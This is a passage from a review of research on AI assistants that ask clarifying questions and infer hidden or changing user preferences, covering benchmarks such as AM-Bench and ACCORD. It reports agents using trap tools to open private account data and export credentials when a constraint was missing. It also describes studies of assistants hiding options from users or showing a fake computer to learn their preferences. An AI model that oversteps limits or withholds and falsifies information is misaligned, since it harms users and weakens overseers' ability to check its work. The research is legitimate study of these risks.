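An assistant cooking an omelette has to choose butter or oil, whereas one answering an ambiguous question can list answers for several meanings. *ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025) tests an assistant that makes breakfast in a text-based simulation of a home. The assistant serves one of 16 invented people, each with about 14 preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food. Five or six usually apply to a given task, and a program checks how many of those the assistant has satisfied. If the assistant forgets to make the tea, every preference about tea counts as violated.

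Patel and colleagues also trained a model for this test with a method called Reflection-DPO. A teacher model, which is given the person's preferences, chooses an action at each step. When the student model chooses a different action, it generates a question that might have led it to the teacher's action. For example, if the teacher added almonds to the cereal, the student might generate a question about toppings. Training reinforces the question if it would have made the teacher's action sufficiently more likely.

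Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had REVOIR ask all its questions before preparing the whole breakfast. To decide whether to ask, REVOIR plans the meal, predicts the result and estimates how many of the likely preferences that result would satisfy. All the assistants in the table used Llama-3.1-70B.

| Assistant | Preferences satisfied, familiar people | Preferences satisfied, new people | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
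| Never asks | 28% | 29% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36% | 37% | 2 |
| Reflection-DPO | 44% | 43% | 10 |
| Asks before every action | 52% | 51% | 22 |
| REVOIR, no examples | 52% | 50% | 2 |
| REVOIR, with examples | 59% | 56% | 2 |
| Knows all the preferences | 66% | 66% | 0 |

REVOIR with examples did much better than the trained model while asking about a fifth as many questions. However, the examples were the complete preference lists of the familiar people, so when REVOIR served one of them, its prompt already included that person's list. The results for new people are the fairer comparison, and REVOIR still led there by 13 percentage points.

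REVOIR asked few questions because it estimated that further answers would not improve the breakfast. The penalty for asking, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues set at only 0.0005, had little to do with it. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that Reflection-DPO's training did not penalise questions, so it had less reason to stop. The assistant that asked before every action wasted some of its 22 questions on things it could have checked itself, such as whether the stove was on medium heat.

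ReAct asked about as many questions as REVOIR but satisfied far fewer preferences, so REVOIR must have asked better questions or made better use of the information it had. The experiment does not separate the two. REVOIR's results also depended heavily on how it represented its belief. The version in the table kept a separate probability for each possible preference. Another version compared six complete lists of preferences, and without examples it satisfied only 33 to 36 percent, no better than ReAct. Ten yes-or-no preferences can be combined in 1,024 ways, so six lists are unlikely to include the right one.

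### Training a model to ask

*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) suggests why language models often guess instead of asking. In standard training, people compare two replies and choose the better one. A complete answer based on a guess tends to look better than a question, because the rater never sees what the question would have led to. Zhang and colleagues instead had simulated users, each with a different meaning in mind, reply to the question, and then judged the resulting answers. If a question and a direct answer did equally well, they preferred the direct answer. Training on these judgments improved the accuracy of final answers by four to five percentage points over standard training.

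Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extend the idea to longer conversations. For each reply the model might give, a simulated user continues the conversation for a few turns. The reward for the reply is then

success at the task − penalty for length + rating for interactivity.

Success is measured by comparing the result with a reference solution, such as the original article in a writing task. Another language model provides the rating. The model then learns to prefer replies with higher rewards. In one example, a user asks for code to split a text file into words. The untrained model also removes common words without being asked, while CollabLLM first checks what the user wants.

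Unlike REVOIR, CollabLLM has been tested with real users. Wu and colleagues asked 201 people to write a document with the help of an untrained model, the same model with instructions to ask questions, or CollabLLM. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6 percent. People also finished 10.4 percent faster than with the untrained model and 15.6 percent faster than with the one instructed to ask questions. One person complained that the model with instructions "asked me the same questions over and over". Someone who used CollabLLM also complained about having to repeat information.

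The training seems to have made the model more willing to ask in general, and better at recognising when to. Wu and colleagues gave a version trained only on coding tasks both ambiguous and clear questions about texts. It asked for clarification on 53 percent of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16 percent for the untrained model. But it also failed to answer 28 percent of the clear ones directly, up from 10 percent.

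CollabLLM needs training tasks with reference solutions, simulated conversations during training, and access to the model's weights. REVOIR needs none of these, and a user can change the penalty for asking a question without retraining. But REVOIR has to simulate replies every time it decides whether to ask, while a trained model only has to write its next message. Training can also produce behaviors that REVOIR has no procedure for, such as suggesting an anecdote for an essay.

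A trained habit of asking may not transfer to another task, even with new training. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues adapted Reflection-DPO to the ambiguous questions, it scored 0.45 with one attempt, worse than answering directly. They suspect that the training rewarded questions that made a terse reference answer more likely, rather than questions that helped the model write a good answer. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) similarly rewards each question by how much the user's reply improves another model's prediction of the correct answer, but it also rewards the final answer, which should limit the problem.

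*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that models with similar accuracy can differ substantially in how efficiently they ask clarifying questions and when they stop. A training reward based only on the final answer would not reflect those differences.

### What REVOIR leaves out

REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can miss questions that are useful only together. Suppose four intents are equally likely, the right action is worth 1, and a safe alternative is worth 0.6 whatever the user wants. Each yes-or-no question rules out half of the intents and reduces the payoff by 0.1. After one question, the best guess is right only half the time, so the safe alternative is still better, and an assistant that looks one question ahead would never ask. Two questions would identify the intent and leave a payoff of 0.8.

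REVOIR also cannot fully mix questions with actions. In the breakfast test, it had no way to ask about a problem it discovered while cooking. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, tested how much the timing of an answer matters. They removed a detail from the instructions for office, coding and other computer tasks and supplied it at different points in the work. In one set of tasks, they measured how often agents succeeded at least once in three attempts.

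| When the agent learned the missing detail | Unclear goal | Unclear source of data |
|---|---|---|
| from the start | 80% | 57% |
| after 10% of the work | 78% | 46% |
| after 30% | 50% | 36% |
| after 50% | 44% | 36% |
| after 70% | 39% | 32% |
| after 90% | 39% | 25% |
| never | 40% | 33% |

REVOIR's approach of asking first looks right for goals, because clarifying a goal lost most of its benefit once 30 percent of the work was done. Details about data lost their value more slowly, and Gulati and colleagues suggest that agents can partly work them out by exploring. An assistant that asks everything in advance may therefore ask about things it would soon have found out itself. Learning the right data source near the end was worse than never learning it, perhaps because the agent had too little time left to redo its work.

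Finally, REVOIR assumes that the user has a definite intent that her answers can reveal. *Vision* (An, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that people sometimes have no fixed preference, or like several options equally well. More questions will not settle the matter in those cases, and the paper suggests that an assistant should either choose an action that is easy to reverse or vary what it does. REVOIR's simulated users always have a definite intent, so it may overestimate how much it would learn from asking someone who has not made up her mind.

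## How language-model agents handle incomplete requests

REVOIR compares the value of asking a question with the value of acting. Most language-model agents have no such procedure and may take dozens of steps with real files and accounts before the user sees a result. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what such agents do when a request leaves something out.

Huang and colleagues divide a specification into three parts. The goal describes the finished result, the context specifies which inputs and tools the agent should use, and the constraints specify what it may not do. They made six incomplete versions of each of 48 fully specified computing and office tasks, each version with one part either ambiguous or missing.

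The experiment tested five models in four harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that assembles its context and carries out its tool calls. Each of the 20 combinations attempted each of the seven versions of every task three times, for 20,160 runs. Nobody replied to the agents' questions during the runs. A run was complete if the agent produced the required result by the required steps, compliant if it broke none of the original constraints, and successful if it was both.

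One task is to find three possible times for a customer meeting and draft the invitation. Two of the available tools are traps. In the full version, their descriptions warn that one opens private account information and the other exports protected credentials, and the request forbids using such tools. In the ambiguous version, the request forbids only clearly secret material, and the descriptions present both tools as part of the final submission. The missing version omits both the prohibition and the warnings, and its request suggests using any validation material that looks useful. An agent that uses either tool still fails the compliance check.

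The other two kinds of gap affect the goal and the context. A request to count the lines in a file becomes a request for "a suitable summary" when the goal is ambiguous, and only names the file when the goal is missing. A request for a sales report omits which data source is authoritative when the context is ambiguous, and also omits how to submit the report when the context is missing.

### What each gap did

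The table shows averages over all 20 combinations. The last column gives an estimate of how often the agents would have succeeded if someone had answered their questions.

| Version | Completed | Compliant | Successful | Tokens per run | Asked a question | Successful if answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 107,000 | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 127,000 | 13.2% | 31.6% |
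| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 120,000 | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 181,000 | 11.7% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 166,000 | 15.6% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 126,000 | 5.8% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 138,000 | 4.9% | 3.2% |

Unclear goals reduced completion by an average of 57.2 percentage points. Unclear context reduced it by 51.3 points and added the most tokens, about 67,000 per run. Huang and colleagues suggest that the agents used these tokens to find and compare possible sources. Unclear constraints reduced completion by only 2.1 points but reduced compliance by 73.0 points.

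The zero for missing constraints overstates the agents' failure, because they had no way of knowing the rule and the meeting request encouraged them to break it. A careful human assistant might have opened the same files. The ambiguous version is a fairer test because it kept some of the prohibition, although the tool descriptions were misleading there too.

Still, the result points to a danger. A user who forgets to state a limit may never learn that the agent crossed it, because the job still gets finished. She would usually notice if she had forgotten to state her goal, since the work wouldn't get done.

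When the goal is missing, it is hard to blame the agents for rarely finishing, since they can't complete a task that nobody has described. The natural response is to ask for the goal, but they did so in less than a third of these runs. Huang and colleagues looked more closely at the model GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness. In 112 of its 141 runs with a missing goal, it broke no rules but did not finish, and in 57 of those 112 it never asked what the user wanted.

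### What answers to the agents' questions would recover

Huang and colleagues made the estimates in the last column without live users. Whenever an agent asked a question, they replaced that run's result with the average for the same model and harness on the full version of the task. Runs without a question kept their original result.

By this estimate, answering the agents' questions would nearly triple the success rate when the goal is missing, from 12.5 to 36.6 percent. When constraints are missing, success would rise only from 0 to 3.2 percent. An agent can tell that it has no goal but not that a constraint is missing, so the agents asked in only 4.9 percent of those runs. Full information would have turned about 65 percent of them into successes, which gives 0.049 × 0.65 ≈ 0.032.

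For the same reason, answers to the agent's questions would help more when the goal is missing than when it is ambiguous. The agent can start work on an ambiguous request, so it asks less often.

These estimates are probably generous because they assume that the user's reply restores everything in the full request, whatever the agent asked, and they exclude any violation the agent committed before asking.

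How often an agent asked depended heavily on its harness. Agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6 percent of runs with incomplete requests, compared with 8.5 to 10.7 percent in the other three harnesses. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3 percent of runs in NullClaw and 3.0 percent in OpenClaw. Models that did well on full requests did not necessarily do well on incomplete ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna were the two most successful models with the full request but came fourth and fifth out of five on the incomplete versions.

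Training can make agents ask questions much more often. In a different test, the trained agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question in response to 85.6 percent of vague instructions, and it was right 84 percent of the time about whether a question was needed. An agent can also state its assumption and carry on, which *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) counts as a separate response in its study of research agents. This may be enough for an ambiguous file summary, which the user can easily have redone, but it helps little after the agent has exported someone's credentials.

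### Preferences that are flexible, impossible or not yet formed

In AM-Bench, the full specification exists from the start and the agent has simply not seen all of it. *ACCORD* (2026) tests agents on preferences that are harder to find out. Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy running shoes. She may have four kinds of preference that she hasn't mentioned:

- **Fixed.** She needs a certain size and will say so if the agent asks.
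- **Flexible.** She would like to pay less than $80, but a slightly higher price would only disappoint her a little. The agent gets partial credit if it misses this preference.
- **Impossible.** She wants a colour that is out of stock. The agent has to discover this, tell her, and find out which colour she would accept instead.
- **Triggered.** She has never heard of carbon-fibre plates, but will want them once the agent mentions a shoe that has them.

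The last kind defeats direct questions. If the agent asks whether she has any other requirements, she will truthfully say no.

The benchmark has 100 shopping tasks in a simulated store with over a million products, and 100 travel tasks with about 14 options for each booking. GPT-5.1 played the user. The table shows how well the two strongest models satisfied each kind of preference in the tasks they completed, on a scale from 0 to 1.

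| Preference | Claude Sonnet 4.5, shopping | GPT-5.1, shopping | Claude Sonnet 4.5, travel | GPT-5.1, travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Flexible | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Impossible | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Triggered | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.49 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the four models tested, satisfied every preference in only 26 percent of shopping tasks and 21 percent of travel tasks. The other models were GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama-3.1-70B. Much stronger models have appeared since, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the scores may be weak evidence of how the best current agents perform.

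Triggered preferences were much harder in the store than in the travel tasks, probably because an agent with 14 travel options is more likely to mention the one that matters. The shopping agents also said very little. Claude averaged 23 actions per completed task but sent the customer only about two messages.

Part of the low score comes from the simulated user, which revealed triggered preferences only 75 to 78 percent of the time. This error is far too small to explain a score of 0.23 on its own. More fundamentally, the agent loses points for preferences the customer never formed. A customer who never hears of carbon-fibre plates, for example, may be happy with shoes that lack them.

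Another prompt required the agent to state before every step whether it was uncertain about the user's preferences. If it was, it had to message the user, and otherwise it had to act. This hardly changed the overall scores of the Claude and GPT models. In the travel tasks, Claude sent 7.5 messages instead of 4.5 and did no better. The weaker models asked so many questions that they ran out of turns, and Llama's completion rate in the travel tasks fell from 96 to 23 percent.

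*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* reports a similar problem with prompting, which led models either to ask about every query or to ask questions too vague to help. The prompt in *ACCORD* makes the agent notice uncertainty but, unlike REVOIR, doesn't make it estimate the value of an answer. For triggered preferences, the agent also needs to know which facts to show the user, and asking a question doesn't supply those facts.

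### Requests that change during the conversation

Users also change their minds. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tested three kinds of change. A user who has asked for a restaurant in New York might add that she is vegan, change the location to Brooklyn, or switch to booking a table.

These conversations were built backwards from existing test problems. By the last message, the user wants exactly what the original problem asked for, so the original answer key still works. In earlier messages, the user leaves out details, gives details that they later correct, or asks for a related task. The table shows GPT-5.5's accuracy when each kind of change happened twice.

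| The user | Maths | Database queries | Search | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| states everything at once | 99.0% | 80.0% | 65.0% | 86.0% |
| adds details | 96.0% | 76.0% | 46.0% | 80.0% |
| corrects details | 97.0% | 77.0% | 61.0% | 90.0% |
| switches tasks | 87.5% | 65.0% | 62.0% | 82.0% |
| does all three | 80.5% | 71.0% | 57.0% | 80.0% |

Switching tasks hurt performance most in maths and database queries, while adding details hurt it most in search. The coding test had only 50 problems, so a difference of four points is two problems. Three other models, including GPT-5.1, scored zero in coding when all three kinds of change occurred. Tack and colleagues found that several agents had used up their allowance of tool calls, so these zeros may reflect the limit more than how well the models understood the user.

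Part of the difficulty is knowing what the user currently wants. Tack and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to describe this after each message in the maths conversations. Its descriptions were right 98 percent of the time after the user had added two details, but only 82 percent of the time after two switches.

In the database test, giving GPT-5.5 an exact summary of the user's current request with every message raised its accuracy after task switches from 65 to 75 percent. This was still below the 80 percent it reached when the user stated everything at once. The old requests were still in the conversation and seem to have interfered with its responses.

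A Bayesian assistant would have trouble here too if it assumed that θ never changes. In the earlier stew example, five actions that suggested salad left the assistant more than 99 percent sure of it. If the cook then switches to soup, the assistant needs six soup actions before it considers soup more likely. If it instead allows a 10 percent chance of a switch before each action, the same five salad actions leave it only 94.5 percent sure, and two soup actions are enough to reverse its belief. The drawback is that it can never become as sure about a cook who doesn't change her mind.

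### Goals hidden by a false belief

People also leave out goals because they misjudge what the agent will do. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks a banking chatbot to pay her rent. She expects it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. Instead, it pays immediately from her current account, which leaves her overdrawn. Her request would have been complete if the chatbot had worked the way she expected.

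Sikes and Sreedharan built 500 planning problems around this idea, in five standard settings such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. In one blocks example, the person wants block 5 on block 1, block 3 on block 4, and block 2 in the robot's hand, but the robot has only the first of these goals. The person also has false beliefs about the starting situation, so her plan won't work. The researchers gave a language model the robot's incomplete goals, both views of the situation, and the person's plan, and asked it to list all her goals and no others.

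None of the models asked a question unprompted, but this is weak evidence of how they usually behave because the prompt told them to name the goals. Sikes and Sreedharan then had the models write questions, which another language model answered in the role of the person. The table shows how often the full list of goals was exactly right. The final request was worded the same way in both conditions.

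| Setting | Gemma, no questions | Gemma, after questions | Qwen, no questions | Qwen, after questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 13% | 42% | 19% | 27% |
| Snacks | 20% | 18% | 24% | 13% |
| Deliveries | 31% | 32% | 39% | 31% |
| Rovers | 22% | 21% | 52% | 37% |
| Satellites | 4% | 8% | 12% | 11% |

Questions helped Gemma a great deal with blocks and hardly at all elsewhere. They made Qwen worse in four of the five settings, partly because it more often added goals the person did not have (in 36 percent of its answers with questions, compared with 11 percent without).

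The simulated person's behavior partly explains these results. It sometimes listed the goals outright, which made the test too easy, and sometimes gave false information, such as saying that the incomplete list was complete. The tests also used small open-weight models (Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3.5-27B), so they provide little evidence about frontier systems. They do show that asking a question can leave an assistant worse off if it trusts a bad answer. The value-of-information argument assumes that the assistant doesn't make this mistake.

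### When there is no complete preference to discover

All of these tests score the agent against preferences that the experimenters wrote beforehand, including the wish for carbon-fibre plates. A real person may not have such a preference until someone asks about it.

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often construct their preferences on the spot from the options and trade-offs they encounter. *DimSteer* (2026) applies this view to writing with AI. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people's preferences vary with whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. An assistant may therefore get a different θ depending on which of these it asks for, with no underlying true preference to show which is right.

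*Beyond expert users* (2026) models a shopper who, at any point, has formed preferences about only some of a product's features. She might know how much she wants to spend on boots but have no view about the depth of the tread. If an assistant assumes she is an expert, its best strategy is to ask about every feature at the start, but she can't answer questions about features she has no view on. The paper argues that assistants should help her form a preference, which might mean explaining what a deeper tread is for. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the related assumption that the person's policy stays fixed while the assistant learns from it.

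One way to keep θ fixed is to define it as what the person would want if she were well informed. This works for the carbon-fibre plates if she would want them no matter how she heard about them. But if her final preference depends on which shoes she saw first, the assistant's actions help determine θ.

The shared reward then no longer protects her. An assistant could show her only the shoes it can easily get, let her form preferences among those, and satisfy them perfectly. To rule this out, the designer has to decide whether to count the preferences she had before, those she has afterwards, or those she would have formed with better information. The designer can't settle this by observing her. The guarantees of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues don't cover this case either.

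A person can also be fully informed and still unable to rank two options. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) represents her preferences with several utility functions instead of one. She prefers one option to another if it is better on all of them, and otherwise she can't compare the two.

Suppose one pair of shoes is 3 points better than another for comfort and 2 points worse for looks. If someone forces her to choose, she has to weigh comfort against looks, and the weight may vary from day to day. With a weight w on comfort, she picks the comfortable pair when

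3w − 2(1 − w) > 0,

which means when w is above 0.4. If w is normally distributed with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, she picks the comfortable pair 84 percent of the time and the other pair 16 percent. An assistant that assumes a single utility function would put the 16 percent down to error, although she made no mistake.

Forcing people to choose between options they can't compare can affect whether an assistant accepts correction. Benavoli and colleagues prove that an assistant with no uncertainty about a person's utility never gains by deferring to her if it models her as making mistakes. Forced choices can make a perfectly rational person appear to make mistakes. They point out that developers usually train language models on such choices, by asking people which of two answers is better without letting them say that they can't compare the two.

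If the assistant allows for incomparable options, deferring to a rational person is never dominated, meaning that no other action is better for her by all of her standards. But acting without her may not be dominated either. An assistance game with several utility functions also has no single number J to maximise, so many pairs of policies may be impossible to rank. Benavoli and colleagues expect that such an assistant would defer more often, because several utility functions are harder to learn than one. Deferring keeps the person in control, but it doesn't help her choose between options she can't compare.

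## Tasks in which each partner sees only part of the picture

In the founding model, the human sees everything the assistant sees, so she can work out what it believes. This is often unrealistic. For example, a user may see only a summary when an assistant searches the web or runs commands on a remote machine. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies what changes when each partner may see things the other cannot.

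Their game gives each partner its own observations, which depend on the state of the world and on both partners' actions. Only the human knows θ, as before, but each partner must now choose actions from its own history of observations and actions. The human can no longer simply calculate the assistant's belief, and finding the best pair of policies is as hard as solving decentralised POMDPs in general.

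### What counts as interference

An assistant's action interferes with the human's observations if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but give her a more informative signal. One signal is more informative than another if someone could produce the second from the first without knowing the true state, but not the first from the second. For example, a complete list is more informative than a copy with some lines removed, because nobody can recover the missing lines from the copy alone.

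Emmons and colleagues distinguish interference from deception. They prove that a human who knows the assistant's policy can form accurate probabilities even if the assistant interferes. The interference leaves her less certain than she could have been, but it does not mislead her. This is limited reassurance, because few real users know their assistant's policy that well.

In simple cases, the best assistant doesn't interfere. Suppose an assistant tries to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics chips, on a machine where logging is off. The installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running the experiment would be worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on first, she runs the experiment only when the installation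 has worked, and gets 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, which reveals its own failures. More generally, an assistant with no private information never needs to interfere.

### An example in which hiding helps

The result changes when the assistant knows something the human doesn't. In another example, a human asks for a list of ten CUDA versions to see which are available, but some of the available ones won't work with her other software. She can see only which versions are available, and the assistant knows only which are compatible. The assistant can do nothing except hide versions from her list. She then picks one, and the pair gets a reward of 1 if it is both available and compatible.

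Suppose versions 2, 5, 7 and 9 are available, and versions 1, 5 and 9 are compatible. If the assistant hides nothing, the human sees four versions, and only two of them work. If it hides every incompatible version, she sees only 5 and 9, and either will work. The assistant can't choose for her because it doesn't know which versions are available. If it left only version 1 on the list, she would see nothing, because version 1 isn't available.

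In the formal game, every combination of available and compatible versions is equally likely, as long as at least one version is both available and compatible. Under these rules, she would pick a working version about 53 percent of the time if she saw the full list, and always if she saw the filtered one. In every optimal pair of policies, the assistant hides something.

The human can take the list at face value and choose anything on it, whereas in the earlier lava example she had to learn a code.

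### Why more information can seem to hurt

As with the answers to REVOIR's questions, free information never hurts a single decision-maker, because she can ignore it. The same argument holds for two partners if the assistant has no private information, because the human then knows which versions the assistant would have hidden and can ignore them herself.

In the CUDA example, she can't do this because the assistant chooses what to hide based on which versions are compatible, and she doesn't know which ones are. She can therefore learn from the filtered list which versions are compatible, which she couldn't learn from the full list. The filtered list doesn't show which incompatible versions are available, but she has no use for that information.

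Emmons and colleagues resolve the apparent contradiction by comparing whole policies instead of single actions. Hiding version 7 is interference on its own, but the policy of hiding every incompatible version is not, because a human who knows the policy can't reconstruct the filtered list from the full one. They prove that every game has an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy doesn't interfere in this second sense. If a policy does interfere, the assistant can switch to a more informative one, and the human can work out the old signal from the new one and act on it as before.

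### Communication and human limitations

If the assistant can send the human unlimited messages without penalty, at least one optimal pair of policies always exists in which the assistant takes no interfering actions. The assistant could show her the whole list and add that only versions 1, 5 and 9 are compatible. Emmons and colleagues caution that reading messages takes effort and that people may misunderstand them. Even so, a short note would usually be better than silent filtering, because it lets her notice if the assistant is wrong about compatibility.

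The assistant has a different reason to interfere when the human is short-sighted. Suppose she is choosing between two computers for a job. Both are built for ordinary processing, but one has an AMD processor and the other an Intel one. She cares a little about the brand and much more about whether a computer is built for graphics chips. The assistant knows neither preference, and will later have to choose between a graphics computer and an ordinary one for her. It can make one of the two ordinary computers look like a graphics computer and see which she picks.

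Getting her preferred brand is worth 1 now, and the right choice later is worth 10. If the assistant shows her the truth, she gets the brand she wants, but the assistant has to guess later, so with all preferences equally likely, the expected total is 1 + 5 = 6. If it shows her the false choice, she gets the right brand only half the time, but the assistant learns the more important preference from her answer, so the expected total is 0.5 + 10 = 10.5.

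This kind of interference is harder to defend than a filtered list, because the assistant shows her a computer that doesn't exist. It is also unnecessary if she plans ahead, since she could use her choice between the two brands as a code for the other preference, though people are unlikely to do that without agreeing on the code first. It would be simpler to let her tell the assistant what she wants. Emmons and colleagues prove that free communication in both directions removes the need for interference even if she is short-sighted, but messages from the assistant alone are not enough. Emmons and colleagues also note that asking her before every decision would be cumbersome, but in this example a single question would be enough.

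A Boltzmann-rational human can do better with less information even when neither partner has private information. In the third example, she has to choose between two options for a command. The worse option is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The full manual tells her which is better and by how much. A short summary tells her only which is better, so that option has an expected value of 4. With β = 1, her choices are:

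| She reads | The better option is worth | She picks it | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| the manual | 7 | 99.9% | 6.99 |
| the manual | 1 | 73.1% | 0.73 |
| the summary | 4 on average | 98.2% | 3.93 |

The manual averages 3.86, slightly less than the summary. It makes her careless when little is at stake, and she loses more from this than she gains by being more careful when the stakes are high. The manual does better when β is below about 0.77, because she then makes so many mistakes that knowing when the stakes are high is more useful.

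The difference is under 2 percent, and it depends on the details of the Boltzmann model. A real person might prefer the summary because it is quicker to read, but this calculation doesn't include reading time.

### How much to hide

Emmons and colleagues tested the trade-off in a simulated shopping game with five products. Each product's value is the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The human sees the first number for every product, and the assistant sees the second for some of them. The assistant can remove products from her view. She then chooses among the rest by a Boltzmann rule, using only the numbers she sees. The assistant's best strategy is to remove the products with the lowest second numbers, counting any number it hasn't seen as 0.5.

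The results for each setting come from 30,000 simulated games. When the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by removing four products, effectively choosing for her, even though it knew only two of the second numbers. When she was more rational, removing products also discarded useful information. An assistant with no private information did worse with each product it removed, while one that knew more had reason to remove more.

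The table gives exact averages for a perfectly rational human, calculated from the rules of the game.

| Products removed | Assistant sees none of the second numbers | Assistant sees all five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

If the assistant could tell her all five numbers, she would average 1.48. Hiding products achieves a little more than half of that improvement. No people took part in the experiment, so it doesn't show how users would react to an assistant that removes options without telling them.

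### Gnomes at Night

In the board game Gnomes at Night, two players move a single token through a maze to find treasure. Each player sees a different set of walls and can move the token only along paths open on their own side. A wall that blocks one player may not block the other, so they have to help each other get past the walls.

Chen, Fried and Topcu (2024), in *Human-Agent Cooperation in Games under Incomplete Information through Natural Language Communication*, built a computer version on a 9 × 9 grid. The players take turns moving one step. Only the human can see the treasure in three of the five rounds, and only the agent can see it in the other two, so sometimes only the agent knows the goal.

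The agent uses a large language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to classify each message from the human under one of nine labels, such as "left", "reject" or "inquiry". It then plans with Monte Carlo tree search. At first it assumes the human can move in any direction. If she rejects a suggested move, it records that a wall blocks her there. When several of its own moves look equally good, it picks the one she asked for. It also suggests her next move, or tells her when a wall prevents it from doing what she wants.

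In the experiment, 150 participants each played with another person, with this agent or with a version of it that couldn't communicate. Pairs with the agent that could communicate took fewer turns than pairs with the one that couldn't in four of the five rounds, and the overall difference was statistically significant. Pairs of people were still more efficient.

In the exceptional round, a long wall cut the treasure off from the rest of the human's side. Pairs of people did far better than either kind of human-agent pair. Chen, Fried and Topcu suggest that the players needed a plan several moves long, while the agent could discuss only the next move. Two people sent about seven messages each per round, but the agent sent almost 18 and its human partner about nine. *Human-Agent Coordination in Games under Incomplete Information via Multi-Step Intent* (2024) studies longer plans in the same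 game, with the goal visible to both players.

### Detours as messages

The mute agent had no way to tell which move its partner wanted. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave it a way to do so in *Learning to Coordinate without Communication under Incomplete Information*. In their version, a seeker who knows where the treasure is can take several steps before the helper takes one. When the seeker needs the helper to cross a wall, it makes a detour whose shape indicates the direction.

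The helper assumes that a seeker who needs no help takes the shortest path. It finds the shortest path through the squares the seeker has visited, removes that path from the route and treats the remaining moves as a message. It learned what these messages mean from 100 recorded routes, using a separate simple pattern recogniser for each of the four directions.

The test covered 50 maze-and-treasure combinations in each of two maze sizes, with 100 trials per combination. Interpreting detours raised success rates by 62 percent in the small mazes and 73 percent in the large ones, compared with a helper that guessed. These rates were within 4 to 7 percent of those of a helper that the seeker could instruct directly, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, the detours took extra steps.

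The seeker also learned more about the helper's walls. Whenever the helper made an unexpected move, the seeker assumed a wall had blocked the move it wanted. In the small mazes, 32 percent of the walls the seeker remembered were wrong with a guessing helper, compared with 14 percent with a helper that could read detours.

Both players were programs, and the seeker used a fixed code that the helper had learned in advance. If a person made a detour because she was lost or exploring, this helper would still look for a message in it.

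### Building from two views

*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the robot also has a private target. A person and a robot arm build a structure from nine coloured pieces. Each partner has a picture of how the finished structure should look from their own side. The structure must match both pictures and use all the pieces, so neither partner knows the full specification at the start.

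The robot keeps an estimate of how likely the person is to have each of four pictures. For each picture, a language model predicts what a person who had it would do, then rates how well the prediction fits her actual moves. This replaces the Boltzmann model, which would have the robot solve a planning problem for every picture. The robot also talks with her, chooses an intermediate goal and proposes a placement. An ordinary program checks whether the placement is physically possible and, if it isn't, returns the reason so that the language model can try again.

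The pilot study had five participants, all graduate students. Each worked, in random order, with the full system, a version that didn't infer the person's picture, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The average trust score before the experiment was 68.6.

| Robot | Participants who finished | Average steps | Trust score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with goal inference | 5 of 5 | 5.2 | 84.9 |
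| Language model without it | 5 of 5 | 6.4 | 81.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 of 5 | 10.2 | 57.1 |

Four participants gave up in frustration after 8 to 14 steps, so the last average is not a completion time. With only five people, the small difference between the two language-model versions could easily be due to chance. The robot's average belief in the correct picture rose after each update, but the robot made only two updates per task.

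In simulations, two reinforcement-learning policies that had trained together finished every task, in an average of five steps. When one of them worked with a language-model planner, the pair never finished within the limit of 15 steps. Two language-model planners succeeded 60 percent of the time. There were only ten runs of each pairing, but the results suggest that the trained policies had learned to cooperate with each other in a way that didn't carry over to other partners. They also suggest that the language-model planners' perfect record with people was probably due in part to the people.

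### Whether language models can pool what they know

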